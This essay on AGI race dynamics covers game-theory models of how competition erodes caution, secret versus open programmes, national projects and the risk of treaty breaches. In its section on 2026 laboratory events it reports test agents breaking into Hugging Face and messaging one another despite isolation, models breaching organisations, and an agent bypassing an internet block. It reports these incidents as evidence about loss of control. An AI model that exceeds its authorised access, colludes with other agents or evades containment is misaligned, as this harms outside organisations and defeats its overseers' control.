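The atomic bomb shows how a race can become more decisive over time. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American government could forecast roughly how long the work would take, and greatly increased funding. That summer the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed this was very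 unlikely, but some scientists were still uneasy when they tested the first bomb in 1945. If AI follows the same course, governments will take the greatest risks when AGI looks close.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider the case where the loser's technology, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster. Both sides then take less care, because each side's own caution protects it less. This case fits AGI better than the original assumption, since an uncontrolled system would be dangerous even if its owner lost the race.

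A state that has fallen behind may be the most dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that if this state is weak or only moderately hostile, it waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology. If it is capable and very hostile, it takes the risk while still behind, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. They also find that making a technology safer can tempt states to use it sooner, which may cancel the benefit.

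*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support for the view that laggards are dangerous. Pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but they added to the player's own risk, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. Fear of falling behind helped to drive unsafe choices, which players' attitudes to risk could not fully explain. The experiment is only a rough guide to how governments would behave, because players put only themselves at risk, whereas an AGI disaster would also harm people who had no part in the decision.

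### How much risk would rivals accept?

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the firms risk disaster whenever the leader's technology is ahead of that research. They race if the risk is low enough and keep to the pace of safety research if it is high enough. In between, either outcome is possible.

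The risk that profit-seeking firms would accept can be alarmingly high. Let *g* be the speed of safety research as a share of the top speed of AI development, and let *b* be the yearly growth of each firm's profits when both race. If the risk is constant, racing forever pays both firms better than staying level with safety research as long as the yearly risk of disaster is below

(1 − *g*) × *b*.

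If profits grow by 10 per cent a year and safety research moves at half its top speed, the firms will accept a risk of disaster of up to 5 per cent a year. Over ten years, a 5 per cent annual risk adds up to about 39 per cent. The firms accept this because they count only the profits they would lose. A government that cared about its citizens' lives should accept much less risk, but one that considered only its own power might behave like the firms. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

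*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes three causes of haste: rivalry, the developer's impatience and its neglect of harm to others. Removing the competitors would leave the other two causes, so a country with the only AGI project in the world might still go too fast.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a more pessimistic argument. If a catastrophe would hurt every racer equally, that harm doesn't affect each racer's decision about whether to go first. Even a poor chance of controlling AGI then looks better than coming second and having no control. This is persuasive if somebody will certainly build AGI anyway. But a treaty is meant to make restraint by one state increase the chance of restraint by the others. If it does, the harm from a catastrophe becomes a reason not to race.

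### Would a secret programme be less safe than an open one?

A secret programme would probably take less care than an open one of the same size. Its managers could not invite outside researchers to test the models, and they would have fewer experts to choose from. They would also be tempted to cut safety tests short, because inspectors might find the site in the meantime. The government would have a strong reason to hide any accident, as the Soviet government did after the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk.

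Secrecy also makes restraint harder for everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh find that if progress stays hidden for a while, a firm that breaks the pace can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), finds that if each firm is too slow to learn that the other has stopped, both may keep going forever, because neither can count on the other to stop in time. The same can happen when each has too little confidence that the other is rational.

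A reasonable counterargument is that a secret programme may not provoke anyone. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite South Africa, which put secrecy ahead of speed, had built six nuclear weapons by 1990, and set off no race with its rivals. By contrast, when the Soviet Union openly launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, the United States hurried its own delayed programme. An American launch failed that December, and another succeeded the next month.

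Even a secret programme can start a race if rivals suspect it exists and overestimate it, as the Americans did with Soviet missiles in the late 1950s. A secret builder might believe that it had no competitors and take its time, but it could hardly be sure, since its own success in hiding would show that others could hide too. On balance, secrecy is likely to make a single project more dangerous, while an open breach is more likely to bring other states into the race.

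### What the laboratories did in 2026

The clearest evidence that competition weakens caution is a change in Anthropic's rules. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect from 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the Armstrong model, in which a leader's caution depends on the size of its lead. The change is evidence of what Anthropic would do in future, but it does not show that the company had already released something unsafe.

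In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, published a brief independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

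These break-ins show that leading developers can fail to contain their systems, which makes loss of control a more credible risk. They are weaker evidence about the effects of racing, because a company with no competitors could also configure a test badly. Haste makes that mistake more likely, but the published findings do not establish that haste was the cause.

OpenAI's pauses in training are evidence that competition does not remove all caution. The company paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. After an agent in training got around a block on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September, OpenAI said it would "pause all other training,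 evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Giving up a release in such a competitive market is a sacrifice, so these decisions are more convincing than a statement of principle. However, they came after incidents or failed tests. OpenAI had also begun releasing an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, two days after rating its hacking ability "Critical", although it limited access to the most dangerous functions.

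Several company leaders say they would like to go slower. Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin* that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered "I think so". Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to achieve. In September he called publicly for a slower pace, and other leaders soon supported him. These statements suggest that at least some developers see the race as a problem of trust, but they are weak evidence of what the same people would do under pressure. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, evidence on the long-term effectiveness of voluntary safety measures is limited.

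### What do companies tell us about states?

Companies and states face different pressures, so we can learn only a little from this record about a national AGI programme. A company can lose customers, staff and lawsuits after an accident. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, so OpenAI could not have kept the incident quiet. A defence ministry could classify a similar accident, and its engineers might go to prison for revealing it.

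But states also have some advantages. A government does not need revenue from its next model, and it can order every laboratory in the country to stop at once. It also has reason to fear a disaster that would kill its own citizens. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that democracies care more than autocracies about avoiding such a disaster, but in their model a democracy still takes less care when it races an autocracy than when it races another democracy. That result depends on their assumption, and there is no AGI race between states to test either against.

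### Could a clear leader afford to be careful?

People who favour racing argue that strength brings safety, a view that *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes and disputes. They argue that a much stronger state can get what it wants without fighting, and that a weaker state would be foolish to attack it. They also argue that if the United States had a long lead in AI, it could use some of that time for testing.

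The Armstrong model supports part of this argument. When all competitors know one another's capabilities and enmity is 0.5, a leader that is 0.25 ahead chooses a safety level of 50 per cent, and one that is 0.5 ahead takes every precaution. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds that a leader who pauses may stay ahead for longer than the size of its lead suggests. A follower advances partly by learning from the leader, and has less to learn as the gap closes. A leader might therefore have more time for safety than it thinks.

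A state that tries to gain a lead may make its rival speed up, which is one of the main objections to racing in *Against racing to AGI*. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a large lead may also encourage a capable and hostile laggard to gamble. A clear lead gives a state more room to be careful, but leaders do not always use it that way. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear planner, who noted that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

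### Would one national project be safer than several companies?

Putting a country's AGI work into a single project would reduce the number of racers, which usually lowers the risk in the Armstrong model. But it might also increase enmity, because governments may fear a foreign government's victory more than companies fear a competitor's. Greater enmity would offset much of the benefit of having fewer racers. Suppose two national projects with an enmity of 1 replace five companies with an enmity of 0.5. If all the racers know each other's capabilities, the risk stays at 67 per cent. If each knows only its own, the risk falls from 72 to 67 per cent.

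Security is a stronger argument for a national project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND report that found companies may need government help to stop a determined state from stealing their models. A government can screen staff, guard buildings and use its intelligence agencies to look for spies. But a single project would also be a more attractive target, and a successful thief might get everything at once.

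Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralise its AGI work, but warns that a careless project could be worse for national security than the current arrangement. She recommends a board of technical experts with legal power to block new training runs, and wants both engineers and senior managers to be able to call an emergency pause. Staff would also have a protected way to report danger. The project's leaders would have to be willing to give up building AGI quickly if they found they could not do it safely.

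These safeguards would make a lawful, openly acknowledged project safer. A government secretly breaking a treaty would find them harder to adopt, because every board member and auditor could expose it. Even an open national project would give great power to whoever controlled it. The argument for centralising is therefore stronger if the main dangers are theft and careless competition than if the government itself might abuse AGI.

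### What if only the careful states obey?

A treaty might stop the careful developers and leave AGI to a careless one that cheats. Suppose that without a treaty a careful state has an 80 per cent chance of building AGI first, with a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and a careless state has a 20 per cent chance, with a 40 per cent risk. The numbers are invented. The total risk is

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 16 per cent.

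Suppose that only the careful state obeys a treaty. If the careless state has a probability *q* of building AGI in secret, the risk of catastrophe is 0.4 × *q*. The treaty makes the world safer if *q* is below 40 per cent, even though the more dangerous state ignores it. If *q* is above 40 per cent, the treaty makes the world less safe, as the critics argue.

A breach that restarts the race could be worse. If the careful state has lost its lead, each side might have an even chance of winning. The careful state might also hurry, so that its own risk doubles to 20 per cent. The total would then be

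0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 30 per cent,

nearly twice the risk without a treaty. If the risk is zero while the treaty holds, a treaty that collapsed in this way would still be worth having, as long as the chance of collapse was below 16 ÷ 30, or about 53 per cent. The comparison matters because a breach almost always looks bad beside full compliance, but full compliance may not have been the alternative.

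The design of the treaty can change these odds. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a simple model in which a side that cheats improves its chance of winning but restarts a race that is dangerous for both sides. The most stable agreement is the one that gives the first side to cheat the smallest advantage.

In Gan's model, a pause becomes less stable over time because the available computing power keeps growing, so a secret project could catch up with the frozen frontier ever more quickly. In one example, the two countries can sustain the pause for 18.9 months. If they also do matching safety research that each can verify, the pause can last 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. The precision of these figures comes from the chosen inputs and deserves little confidence. But the general point that growing computing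 power makes a pause less stable supports the MIRI draft's limits on chip production.

### What probability do experts give?

The most relevant expert estimate comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), based on a survey of 272 AI experts about 24 risks in late 2025. The survey had three rounds, and the experts saw one another's reasoning between rounds. One risk was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states rush out AI systems to gain an advantage and so become more likely to release unsafe ones. On average, the experts put the chance of this causing catastrophic harm by late 2030 at 16.6 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 12.0 to 21.6) if organisations and governments took no additional measures.

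"Catastrophic" here covers much more than human extinction. It includes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy, so a very expensive cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify. The experts gave "dangerous capabilities" a higher figure, 21.5 per cent, but the two percentages cannot simply be added, because a rushed release of a dangerous model could fall under both. Saeri and colleagues also point out that the percentages summarise beliefs, not measured frequencies.

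Estimates of the probability of extinction are lower and cover a longer period. Saeri and colleagues cite an earlier forecasting tournament in which the estimate for human extinction from AI this century was roughly 3 per cent. The higher figures from Amodei and Bengio are for outcomes that each defined more loosely.

None of these numbers isolates the effect of a treaty breach. That would require separate estimates for a world in which states keep the treaty and one in which a state breaks it. The nearest comparison in the survey is a scenario with what Saeri and colleagues call pragmatic mitigations, in which the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics falls to between 5 and 10 per cent. The drop of at least 6.6 percentage points reflects what the experts expected from practical safety measures in general, which did not have to include a treaty.
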